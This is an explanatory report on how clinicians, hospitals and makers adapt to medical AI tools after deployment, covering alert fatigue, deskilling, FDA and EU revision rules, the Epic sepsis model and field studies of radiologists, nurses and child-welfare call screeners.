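# Whether people or AI tools adapt after deployment, and what this does to skill, workflow and error detection

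## What it means for a person or a tool to adapt after deployment

Adaptation after deployment is the change that follows when an AI tool, or an older kind of automation, enters professional work and does not quite fit it. Sometimes people adapt by learning when to rely on the tool, rearranging their day around it, or no longer practising the part of the job it now covers. The maker, or the organisation that bought the tool, can also change the tool. Which of these happens matters for safety, because people who have adapted closely to a tool may work badly without it and may be slow to notice its errors.

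The children's intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan added an alert to its electronic records for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the software detected signs of sepsis, it prompted the bedside nurse to complete a second check. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, the hospital team's own account, reports that the alert fired more than twice as often as desirable, and often after staff had already recognised the sepsis. Routine respiratory therapy set off about 15% of the alerts. If a nurse did not fill in the follow-up form exactly as the software required, the alert kept coming back.

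The user adapts if nurses in that position learn to close the alert unread, a risk the team itself raised. The tool adapts if the hospital changes the threshold at which the alert fires. Both adapt if the hospital raises the threshold and the nurses also reorder their shift around the second check. Neither adapts if the alert keeps misfiring and the nurses keep answering every one. "Adapt" does not imply improvement here, since it includes a nurse who stops reading alerts.

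When a tool produces too many alerts, clinicians can dismiss them or the hospital can narrow the alert criteria, but both responses can miss patients who need attention. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of medication alerts, describes a large academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on review. A clinician who dismissed every alert would usually have been right, but would have missed about four significant alerts per admission. The centre withdrew the system and introduced narrower criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The team replaced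 it with a statistical model and chose a cutoff meant to limit the burden on staff. The model then identified 76% of septic patients, below the target of 80%.

### Levels of change and who controls them

After a hospital deploys a sepsis alert, the changes people make can range from how a nurse looks at the alert to how the hospital is staffed. Changes to the tool can range from adjusting a numerical setting to signing a new contract.

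| Side | Level | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Attention | A nurse closes the alert without reading it | The individual, often without deciding to |
| User | Procedure | The ward checks for sepsis at fixed hours instead of after each alert | Ward managers and senior clinicians |
| User | Skill | A nurse gets better or worse at recognising sepsis unprompted | The individual, and whoever allots training and practice |
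| User | Staffing | The hospital cuts the post of a nurse who made sepsis rounds | Hospital management |
| Tool | Settings | The alert fires at a higher heart rate | Clinical and IT staff, if the maker leaves the setting open |
| Tool | Interface | A pop-up becomes a coloured mark on the patient list | The maker, sometimes the hospital |
| Tool | Retraining | Engineers fit the model again on newer patients | The maker, sometimes with a regulator's consent |
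| Tool | Replacement | The hospital buys a different product | Hospital management, or the maker by withdrawing the old one |

Any change to the tool, even a new alert threshold, is a revision. Retraining, or fitting a model again on new data, is a more fundamental revision because it changes the model's outputs. A locked model's parameters stay fixed after release until the maker issues a new version, so a hospital that uses one can change the cutoff on the model's score but not how the model calculates the score. Makers of medical devices can also submit a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that the regulator approves in advance along with the device.

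Clinicians who control a tool's settings adjust them after deployment. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes cancer-care teams whose work groups decided which patient-reported symptoms should trigger an alert. The thresholds were hotly debated, and the groups revisited them many times after launch. Managers saw on their dashboards that pain on the day after surgery, which is normal, was triggering many alerts, so the teams stopped certain questions from triggering alerts in the first two to three days.

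Elsewhere, frontline staff have no such control. Britain's National Health Service locks down its computers, so new software needs formal approval. *Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes* reports that when Skype, which some clinics used for video appointments, upgraded itself automatically, it stopped working on clinical terminals until someone with administrator rights re-authorised it. Clinicians had to adapt to an upgrade that had not made the tool fit their needs any better, and some clinics had to fall back on the telephone.

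Even where revision is possible, someone has to take responsibility for it. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* reports, from interviews with staff at European hospitals, that buying an AI tool often depended on one motivated physician. That physician tended to lack the time or technical knowledge to see the whole process through and relied on informal help from IT colleagues.

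Attention, by contrast, shifts without anyone's approval. One such shift is usually called alert fatigue, which *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* defines as a rise in overrides (decisions to reject the tool's output) together with a shift from deliberate to quick, habitual judgement. The same review cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more, than nurses who received fewer than 10. Part of that evidence is self-reported at a single point in time, so it cannot establish cause. If people can change by habit but changing the tool takes a working group, a reasonable first guess is that people will usually adapt before the tool does.

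### Mutual adaptation, and when it stops

Management researchers were writing about two-sided, or "mutual", adaptation long before hospitals bought AI. In *Implementation as mutual adaptation of technology and organization* (1988), Leonard-Barton described how a new technology and the organisation installing it both change to remove the misfits between them. Leonard-Barton added in *The role of process innovation and adaptation in attaining strategic technological capability* (1991) that, as a rule of thumb, the greater the benefit a firm wants from a new system, the more it should expect to change itself.

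Yen, McAlearney and colleagues (2017), in *Health Information Technology (HIT) Adaptation*, applied the idea of adaptation to hospital computing, where they thought people were measuring the wrong things. Adoption is the decision to invest in a system, and acceptance is the staff's commitment to using it. Adaptation is the long period of work around both, in which people install and maintain the software, rewrite procedures and train colleagues. Yen and colleagues argue that adoption is an arbitrary point at which to stop measuring, because new versions keep arriving.

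Tyre and Orlikowski studied how organisations modify new process technologies and found that adaptation came in bursts, rather than as the steady accumulation of small improvements that the learning curve suggests. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, their article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a burst of activity just after installation, a sharp drop in effort after the first few months of use, and then a stable period in which people take the technology for granted. *Windows of Opportunity*, their 1994 research paper, traces later bursts to events that do not fit expectations or to discoveries by users. Between bursts, the technology and its surroundings "congeal", often with problems still unsolved. The cancer-care teams, who repeatedly returned to the thresholds, seem to be an exception, or watching a dashboard may have kept giving them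 reasons to adapt.

Workflow lock-in occurs when staffing, procedures or payment depend on a tool, which makes the tool hard to remove or change. Congealing is the mild form of this lock-in. Suppose a hospital ends its manual sepsis rounds because an alert covers them, and gives the nurses' hours to another ward. If the alert later proves poor, the hospital will have to find those hours again to switch it off. The hospital depends on the alert because of its rota and budget, even if every nurse can still spot sepsis.

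### Lost skill and missed errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how people come to depend on automation, drawing mainly on industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement erodes the abilities it relies on.

An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. Knowledge also fades without use, since people recall best what they use often. The operator takes over when something is already wrong with the plant, and so needs more skill than usual.

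Deskilling is a decline, caused by regular use of a tool, in how well someone does a task without it. For example, a nurse has lost skill in this sense if they used to recognise most septic children but, after three years with an alert, recognise fewer when the system is down. Researchers have looked for deskilling in doctors who perform colonoscopies with and without AI.

Bainbridge also reported a worry about the next generation of operators. The automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and later recruits could not be expected to have those skills. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the tool did the work during training. For example, a nurse who trained on a ward where a sepsis alert was always on may never have learned to recognize early sepsis. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people with their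 own earlier performance. To detect never-skilling, they have to compare people with colleagues who trained without the tool, because someone who never learned the skill has no better earlier performance to compare with.

Automation bias can affect someone whose skills are intact. It means following a tool's wrong output, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a competent nurse may walk past a drowsy, grey-looking child because no alert has appeared, when the same nurse might have stopped if the alert had been switched off. Automation bias therefore appears while the tool is running and wrong, whereas deskilling appears when the tool is gone. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect to automation bias, leading people to disregard the tool, but one ward could have both problems if its nurses dismiss alerts and also take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

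Bainbridge partly explained why operators monitor quiet screens poorly. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also monitor a machine poorly after it has performed acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

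### One wrong case, or a rising error rate

Case-level detection means noticing that a tool is wrong about the patient or aircraft at hand. Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the human who must approve them has no firm basis for choosing which to accept, however attentive they are. In practice, people often have information the tool lacks, such as how the child in the bed looks, and how much that helps is an empirical question.

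Population-level detection is an organisation noticing, from accumulated data, that the tool's error rate has changed. It finds changes that no individual could. The emergency department's model caught 76% of septic patients instead of 80%, and no doctor would notice four more missed in every hundred during a shift. Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of revised criteria set on electronic early‐warning infection alerts*, studied a New York hospital system that gave its sepsis alert a heart-rate threshold of 120 beats a minute for women admitted to give birth. They compared alert rates in the eight months before the change and eight months after it. They also read the charts of patients with a recorded sepsis diagnosis to find any whose sepsis had begun without a prior alert, because a drop in alerts looks like success even if the alert has started to miss people.

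Override rates are the most convenient data for studying adaptation, but they are among the hardest to interpret. The review of medication alerts gives a median override rate of 87% for warnings about drug interactions, with a range across health systems from 49% to 96%. Such a figure combines clinicians who judged a warning and rightly rejected it with those who no longer read warnings. Overrides can also change the tool. One proposed remedy for alert fatigue is software that learns each prescriber's responses and suppresses alerts accordingly. If a doctor has been dismissing good warnings out of habit, the software could learn to withhold them. This would be a feedback loop, in which people's responses to a tool change the data later used to judge or retrain it. Bainbridge described an older, related problem in which automatic control can "camouflage" a failing system by compensating for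 the drift, so that no trend appears until the drift is beyond control.

### How the research divides

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) sorts 50 works by who adapts to whom. People adapt to the AI in 12 of them, the AI adapts to people in 8, and both adapt in 7. Neither adapts in the remaining 23, because these use single-shot designs, which leave no room for either side to change.

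The counts of 12 for people and 8 for tools reflect what researchers have built and tested, and don't show that people adapt 50% more often than tools do in workplaces, where the pattern could be quite different. Moghaddam and Alipour wanted to map the mechanisms of adaptation, and they stopped searching when a full pass over new candidates added no new category to their scheme. Under that rule, they had no reason to keep collecting studies of a mechanism they had already found, such as doctors changing their habits. The collection also includes robots, computer games and chatbots that moderate group discussions. Its adapting tools are typically programs that adjust themselves during use, for instance by learning a writer's preferences from edits, which is quite different from a hospital committee raising a threshold.

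Such figures depend strongly on which papers a review selects. In another review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) report two-way adaptation in 84% of the papers they reviewed, compared with 14% in the later review. They had searched for "co-adaptation" and related terms, and had required two-way learning for inclusion.

Only 11 of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's tally observe people and AI together for more than a single episode. This may be the more informative number in the tally. Skill fades and routines settle over months, so the other 39 works could not have recorded either change, whether the people or the AI were adapting.

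## Regulatory records of how often medical AI tools are revised

Regulators' files on medical devices go back years, so they can record slow changes that a single-session study would miss. In the United States, makers file with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). These filings are the closest available to a complete count of revisions, but they cover only what makers do and omit changes by hospitals, such as moving an alert threshold.

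### Why a revision can require a new submission

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on sale. The FDA evaluates the device once and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A locked model fits that expectation because it always gives the same result for the same input, so an X-ray scored 0.8 in January will also score 0.8 in December. Tests done before release therefore still describe the software, although its accuracy can fall if the patients change.

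Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a company must submit a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if the intended use changes in a major way. This covers improvements as well as risks, so a company that retrains a model to improve patients' outcomes significantly will probably need a new 510(k) clearance before it can sell the new version. For smaller changes, the company assesses the risk itself and keeps a record, which FDA investigators can ask to see.

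### What the filings contain

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, counted updates to medical AI devices by tracing which earlier devices each submission cited. They took the FDA's list of 521 AI authorisations up to October 2022 and added 46 later ones that cited a listed device as their predicate. They counted a submission as an update if its predicate was an earlier AI device from the same maker with the same FDA product code. The 567 authorisations covered 416 separate devices. Makers had updated 101 of these (24%) at least once, and reported retraining on new data for six (1.4%).

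Updates came a median of 17 months after the previous authorisation, with gaps ranging from three and a half months to about six years. Most devices had no updates, so these figures exclude them. Because many devices were too new to have had a second version, Wu and colleagues also used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each device only for the time it was under observation. The estimated chance of any update was 20% within two years, 30% within four and 35% within seven. The estimated chance of reported retraining levelled off at 1.7%.

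Most of the updates were more like new products than repairs. The types of change give some idea of what each update did for hospitals that already had the device. The counts total more than 101 because one device could change in several ways.

| What changed | Devices | Example | Likely effect for existing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction task | 55 | A wrist-fracture detector also covers ankles and elbows | A new function, perhaps with no change to the old one |
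| Software or hardware outside the model | 37 | A new desktop application | May fit the tool better to daily work |
| Model, in unspecified ways | 22 | "Improved quality of algorithms" | Unknown |
| Type of input | 21 | A mammogram reader accepts 3D scans | Helps hospitals that buy new scanners |
| Model design | 13 | A different kind of neural network | May change the results |
| Training data | 6 | A prostate tool retrained on 400 scans | Changes the results on the existing task |
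| Patient group | 5 | A sleep-study tool accepts children | Extends the tool to new patients |

Wu and colleagues infer that makers have a stronger commercial reason to advertise new features than to retrain the original model. Extending a wrist fracture detector to ankles can win new customers, whereas improving the wrist model mainly helps hospitals that have already bought it. A company with few customers may also lack the money for the data, computing and expert labelling that retraining requires.

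The true number of retrained devices is probably higher than six. A maker would almost certainly have to train a detector on ankle images to extend it to ankles, but the filing counts as retraining only if it mentions new data. Even if all 22 unspecified changes were retraining, the total would be 28 devices, or just under 7%. The method would also miss an update if the maker cited a competitor's product as the predicate.

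The filings leave out minor changes that makers record only in their own files, along with everything hospitals do locally. The cancer-care teams who kept revisiting their alert thresholds, for example, would not appear in this data. So the filings cannot show that tools stay the same in daily use, but they do suggest that makers rarely refit the model itself. Any adaptation between versions would then have to come from local settings and users' habits.

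### Retraining for a new hospital

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment on what retraining can achieve, using models that look for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sick patients a model catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals a probability:

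AUC = P(a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it)

A model with an AUC of 1 ranks every sick patient above every healthy one, and a model with an AUC of 0.5 ranks them no better than chance. A hospital cannot raise a model's AUC by changing the alert threshold, because this leaves the ranking of patients unchanged and only trades missed cases for false alarms.

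The team trained separate models on X-rays from three places: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Stanford Health Care in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested each model at the other two sites, retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from the new site, and tested it again at both the new site and the original one. Across the six pairings, retraining raised the AUC at the new site by 0.075 on average and lowered it at the original site by 0.176. The NIH model had an AUC of 0.645 in Boston. Retraining on Boston X-rays raised that to 0.883 but lowered the model's AUC on NIH patients from 0.835 to 0.691.

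A careful manufacturer might see smaller losses. Wu and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights using only X-rays from the new site, and they note that mixing the training data or freezing part of the network could change the result. The losses also do no harm if the original hospital keeps its old version. The results support giving each hospital its own version rather than sending one retrained model to all of them. But each hospital would then need thousands of labelled images and someone to test its version, and the 510(k) rules of the time did not allow site-specific retraining.

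### How a predetermined change control plan works

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, explains the process with invented examples. In one, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level suggest the patient is becoming unstable. The maker expects to retrain the software later to reduce false alarms.

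1. The maker puts a plan in its application to sell the device. The plan describes the change (retraining on more data), sets out how the maker will carry it out and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. The test includes pass marks: here, significantly fewer false alarms, with the share of unstable patients detected staying within a fixed margin of the original.
2. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it finds problems that the maker cannot resolve, it may authorise the device without the plan.
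3. Once the device is on sale, the maker collects the data, retrains the model and tests it by the agreed method.
4. If the model passes, the maker can release it without another submission. It records the change, updates the labelling and tells users.
5. If the model fails, or the maker departs from the agreed method, the plan no longer covers the change, and releasing it would probably require a new submission.

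If the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker cannot advertise this under the plan, because the FDA never reviewed tests of prediction. A plan can, however, include changes for particular hospitals. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a certain disorder and updates it only at the sites concerned. A plan can thus permit the sort of local version that the pneumothorax results support. The FDA also asks makers whether they can roll back an update.

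One device with such a plan is Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans for signs of a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its maker, IMVARIA, added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to a model that had used only the scan. In a paper from the company, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 300 patients. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original performance targets and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The new version caught 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and the old one caught 34, a difference that chance could explain.

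IMVARIA trained the new component on the same group of patients as the first version and tested it on the 300 patients whose results had supported the original authorisation. This allows a direct comparison between the versions, but it can't show whether the new one works well at a hospital with different patients.

Few makers have asked for this freedom. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first came in the third quarter of 2023 and the final guidance only in December 2024, so the low share may partly reflect how new the scheme was. Dabek and colleagues conclude that unidentified barriers remain. A company may also get a plan approved and never use it to change its device.

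The public record of the plans is also incomplete. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 74% of the plans included a way to notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to labelling or instructions, and 33% on a notice in the software. A nurse who has learned how often an alarm is false may not read a revised label, and could keep treating the new version like the old one.

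### European rules on modification

Two separate sets of European rules govern when a change to a medical AI tool requires a new conformity assessment, the check a device must pass before sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a "significant change" can require one. The AI Act requires one for a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, a category that includes many medical devices. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act exempts changes the maker defined and documented at the first assessment, but doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. The Act's "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in device law.

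Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the device's documentation. On that reading, if a company's product relies on another firm's language model, the product could need a new assessment because that firm retrains the model.

China's regulator normally treats any change to the algorithm as major, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Retraining on new data is major only if it changes performance by a statistically significant amount; otherwise, the maker can handle it internally. This test is clearer than "substantial", though a significant change is harder to detect with a small test set.

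Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead makers to keep a model static once it is on the market. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to device law. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome this but object that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, so it would not cover a model that keeps learning from new patients in ways nobody specified. The proposal was still under negotiation in August 2026, and a separate law adopted that July had delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements until August 2028. If European makers respond as American ones have so far, allowing them to file plans will not by itself lead to much retraining.

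### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It built its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

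Researchers at Michigan Medicine, which used Epic's sepsis prediction model, tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, because a warning then is too late to help. The AUC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Press accounts said the model sorted patients correctly 63% of the time, which is true of pairs of patients (one with sepsis and one without) but does not mean that 63% of its alerts were right. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

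Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the problem to the training data. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records, so the model was partly predicting who would be billed for sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals and departments.

A customer's researchers detected the fault at the population level, by comparing stored scores with patient outcomes. Doctors on the wards did notice the alerts. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* recounts that the model sent so many that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off, which are both ways of adapting to a poor tool.

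The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the older model looked accurate if researchers counted predictions made after tests or treatment for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole stay, 62% using only data from before they met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs that clinicians were already considering sepsis. A hospital that checked the model over whole stays could easily have missed the fault, and retraining on such records can set up a feedback loop.

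Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in November 2022, a little over a year after the Michigan results appeared. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents that recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. These changes address the faults the Michigan team identified, though the timing alone does not prove that their study prompted the overhaul.

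*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Some of the large gain over the first version's 0.63 may reflect differences between the hospitals studied, since outside estimates for the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Version 2 still produced many false alerts, which can happen with a rare condition even when a model ranks patients well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model flags 40 of them along with 10% of the other 950. It then produces 40 true alerts and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its alerts are wrong. Hospitals therefore still have to adapt after a major revision by the maker. The paper recommends that they test the model locally, plan their workflows around false positives and silence some alerts.

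### For and against locking

When a model is locked, the FDA's tests apply to the same software that patients encounter, and a radiologist who learns that the tool misses small pneumothoraces can still rely on that knowledge next year. Retraining can make both the test results and the radiologist's knowledge out of date. In the pneumothorax experiment, retraining made every model perform worse at its original site, and a hospital that received such an update without testing it might not find out for some time.

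The argument against locking a model is that its accuracy still varies. Patients, equipment and medical practice change, and a model that suits one hospital may do badly at another. Epic's first model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Locking preserves those weaknesses. Some faults also appear early. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had recalls, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation.

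Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone measures a tool's performance after release. Wu and colleagues note that the FDA does not require this monitoring for 510(k) devices, so a locked model can be wrong at a new hospital for years with no record of it. A frequently retrained model needs even more checking because each version could have new faults. This checking is harder to organise when models are trained locally. Epic's first model had the same coefficients everywhere, so a test in Michigan was a warning to hundreds of other hospitals. When each hospital trains its own version, a good result at one is weaker evidence about the next. Health systems also commonly install sepsis tools without validating them locally.

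## Field studies of clinicians and analysts working with AI tools

Regulatory filings record how makers change their tools, but not what happens afterwards on a ward or in a call centre. Researchers have studied this by watching people at work or reading logs and transcripts of the work. Some followed radiologists, nurses or security analysts for months, while others spent only a few days with child-welfare staff. In most of these workplaces, staff did far more of the adjusting than the tool's makers.

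Some adjustments work around the tool's mistakes, as when a user spots a wrong output and acts on better information. Others are habits that accommodate the tool. For example, a doctor who uses note-taking software might start saying examination findings aloud so that the software records them. People can also change their standard of good work, for instance if managers start to treat agreement with the tool as a sign of competence. These changes affect errors differently, and developers can see some much more easily than others.

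### Radiologists who checked the tool and radiologists who dismissed it

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe ten months of fieldwork, starting in January 2019, at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. They compared three departments, each with its own AI tool. One marked possible nodules (small spots that may be cancer) on CT scans of the lungs, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand.

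The vendors had updated the lung and breast tools several times in earlier years, but all three tools stayed the same during the study. In every department, the radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the AI result. The AI result usually differed from their judgement and came without an explanation.

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results. When the tool marked a spot they had not, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to the diagnosis. These checks, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", took extra time but gave the doctor grounds for accepting or rejecting a mark.

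The breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes a case. They had learned to expect the tool to mark harmless tissue and mostly dismissed its marks after a glance, which one called "blowing it off". The problem for the children's radiologists was that their textbook shows one standard hand for each year of age, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. One of them judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, saw that the tool put him close to 10, checked the same X-ray and textbook again, and stayed with 8 or 9.

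Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors question a tool when it reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have something else to check it against. A CT scan gives doctors many images and settings to search through, while a bone-age reading relies on a single X-ray. Published accuracy does not seem to explain when doctors question a tool. The bone-age tool had matched specialists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of test cases, although a tool can match those verdicts and still be wrong about the age by several months.

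The radiologists either fitted the tools to their practice themselves or decided that it was not worth doing. At least one change to the tools was available. The method behind the bone-age tool could map the parts of the X-ray that most influenced its estimate, which the radiologists kept asking about, but Urbanside had not installed this feature.

Nobody knows whether the breast radiologists' habit harmed patients, because the hospital lacked full information on their later outcomes. In one case, a radiologist recalled a woman because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who read the new images judged the area benign. The tool may have been right not to mark it, but confirming that would take years of follow-up.

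The lung radiologists' closer engagement with the tool also changed what they considered a finished job. When the AI results failed to load one afternoon, one radiologist messaged a technician, then telephoned, and put the case aside while waiting. After learning that the service was down, the radiologist reread the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without the AI results. A colleague who had moved from a hospital without the tool called it "mission-critical". Both doctors still read every scan unaided before they saw the tool's marks, so neither episode is evidence of lost skill, but a department that feels this way about a tool will find it harder to give up.

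### Nurses who made the warnings usable

At Urbanside each radiologist dealt with the tool alone, while Duke University Hospital in North Carolina gave much of that work to a group of nurses. Its emergency department uses Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system built at Duke that estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis. In the months before the launch on 5 November 2018, the project team settled the workflow with rapid response nurses based in the cardiac intensive care unit, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. The nurses were to review the system's output and pass warnings to the emergency doctors.

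The plan did not specify how a nurse from another unit should tell a doctor that software had flagged the doctor's patient. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a WIRED article, describes doctors who responded with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the system had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer, because the warning came from an algorithm. The nurses developed new workflows that made the warnings more acceptable. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules.

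The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins use the term "repair work" for mending the relationships that a new tool breaks. *Repairing Innovation*, their Data & Society report on Duke, finds that nurses did most of this work. They worked around the hierarchy between doctors and nurses and chose carefully how to present each risk score. The study lasted two years, according to PS News (2023). An earlier phase included about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation (Elish, 2018).

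Elish describes the research as a collaboration with the Duke team, and she co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a case study of the tool, with Sendak, Futoma and others who worked on it. That gave her access, but it might also have softened her account. Her finding that nurses did a great deal of unrecognised work is easier to believe because it is not especially flattering to the developers.

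The nurses adjusted their habits to the tool but did not correct it. Whether a nurse delivered a risk score bluntly or tactfully did not change the score, but it could change the doctor's response. Someone who studied only the warnings and the treatments that followed could easily credit the model with an effect that was partly due to the nurses. Another hospital that installed the same software without a similar team of nurses might get worse results and not know why.

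### Call screeners and the miscalculated scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has provided an unusually good test of whether users catch a tool's mistakes. Since August 2016, staff on its child-abuse hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items from county records into a risk score from 1 to 20. Before generating a score, staff check the details of a report, add relevant people in the household and look up names in the county's data, according to the county human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). A call screener then recommends whether to send the report for investigation, or "screen in" the report, and a supervisor decides. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", which only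 a supervisor can override.

For a time, a fault in the live database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some families. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared this with what staff saw and did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before staff began using the tool.

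The tool clearly changed which reports staff screened in for investigation. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, probably because the county investigates as many as it can. But among reports that met the tool's threshold for a mandatory screen-in, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

But staff did not follow the wrong scores blindly. They overrode the mandatory label in 34% of all cases that displayed it, and in 43% of those that displayed it only because of the fault. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, staff ordered investigations about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too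 low as when the label appeared.

This is encouraging, but staff corrected errors unevenly. They noticed many scores that were too low, but when scores were too high, the pattern of correction was clear only in the top band. They still sent 57% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory for investigation. That figure is not an error rate, because some of those families may have needed an investigation given what the caller had said.

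De-Arteaga and colleagues also had to use the tool's own corrected score as their standard, and that score is only a prediction. The investigation results provide some independent evidence, suggesting that staff had recognised real need. In the 11-to-15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The county has these results only for families it investigates, so the comparison cannot show how many children staff missed.

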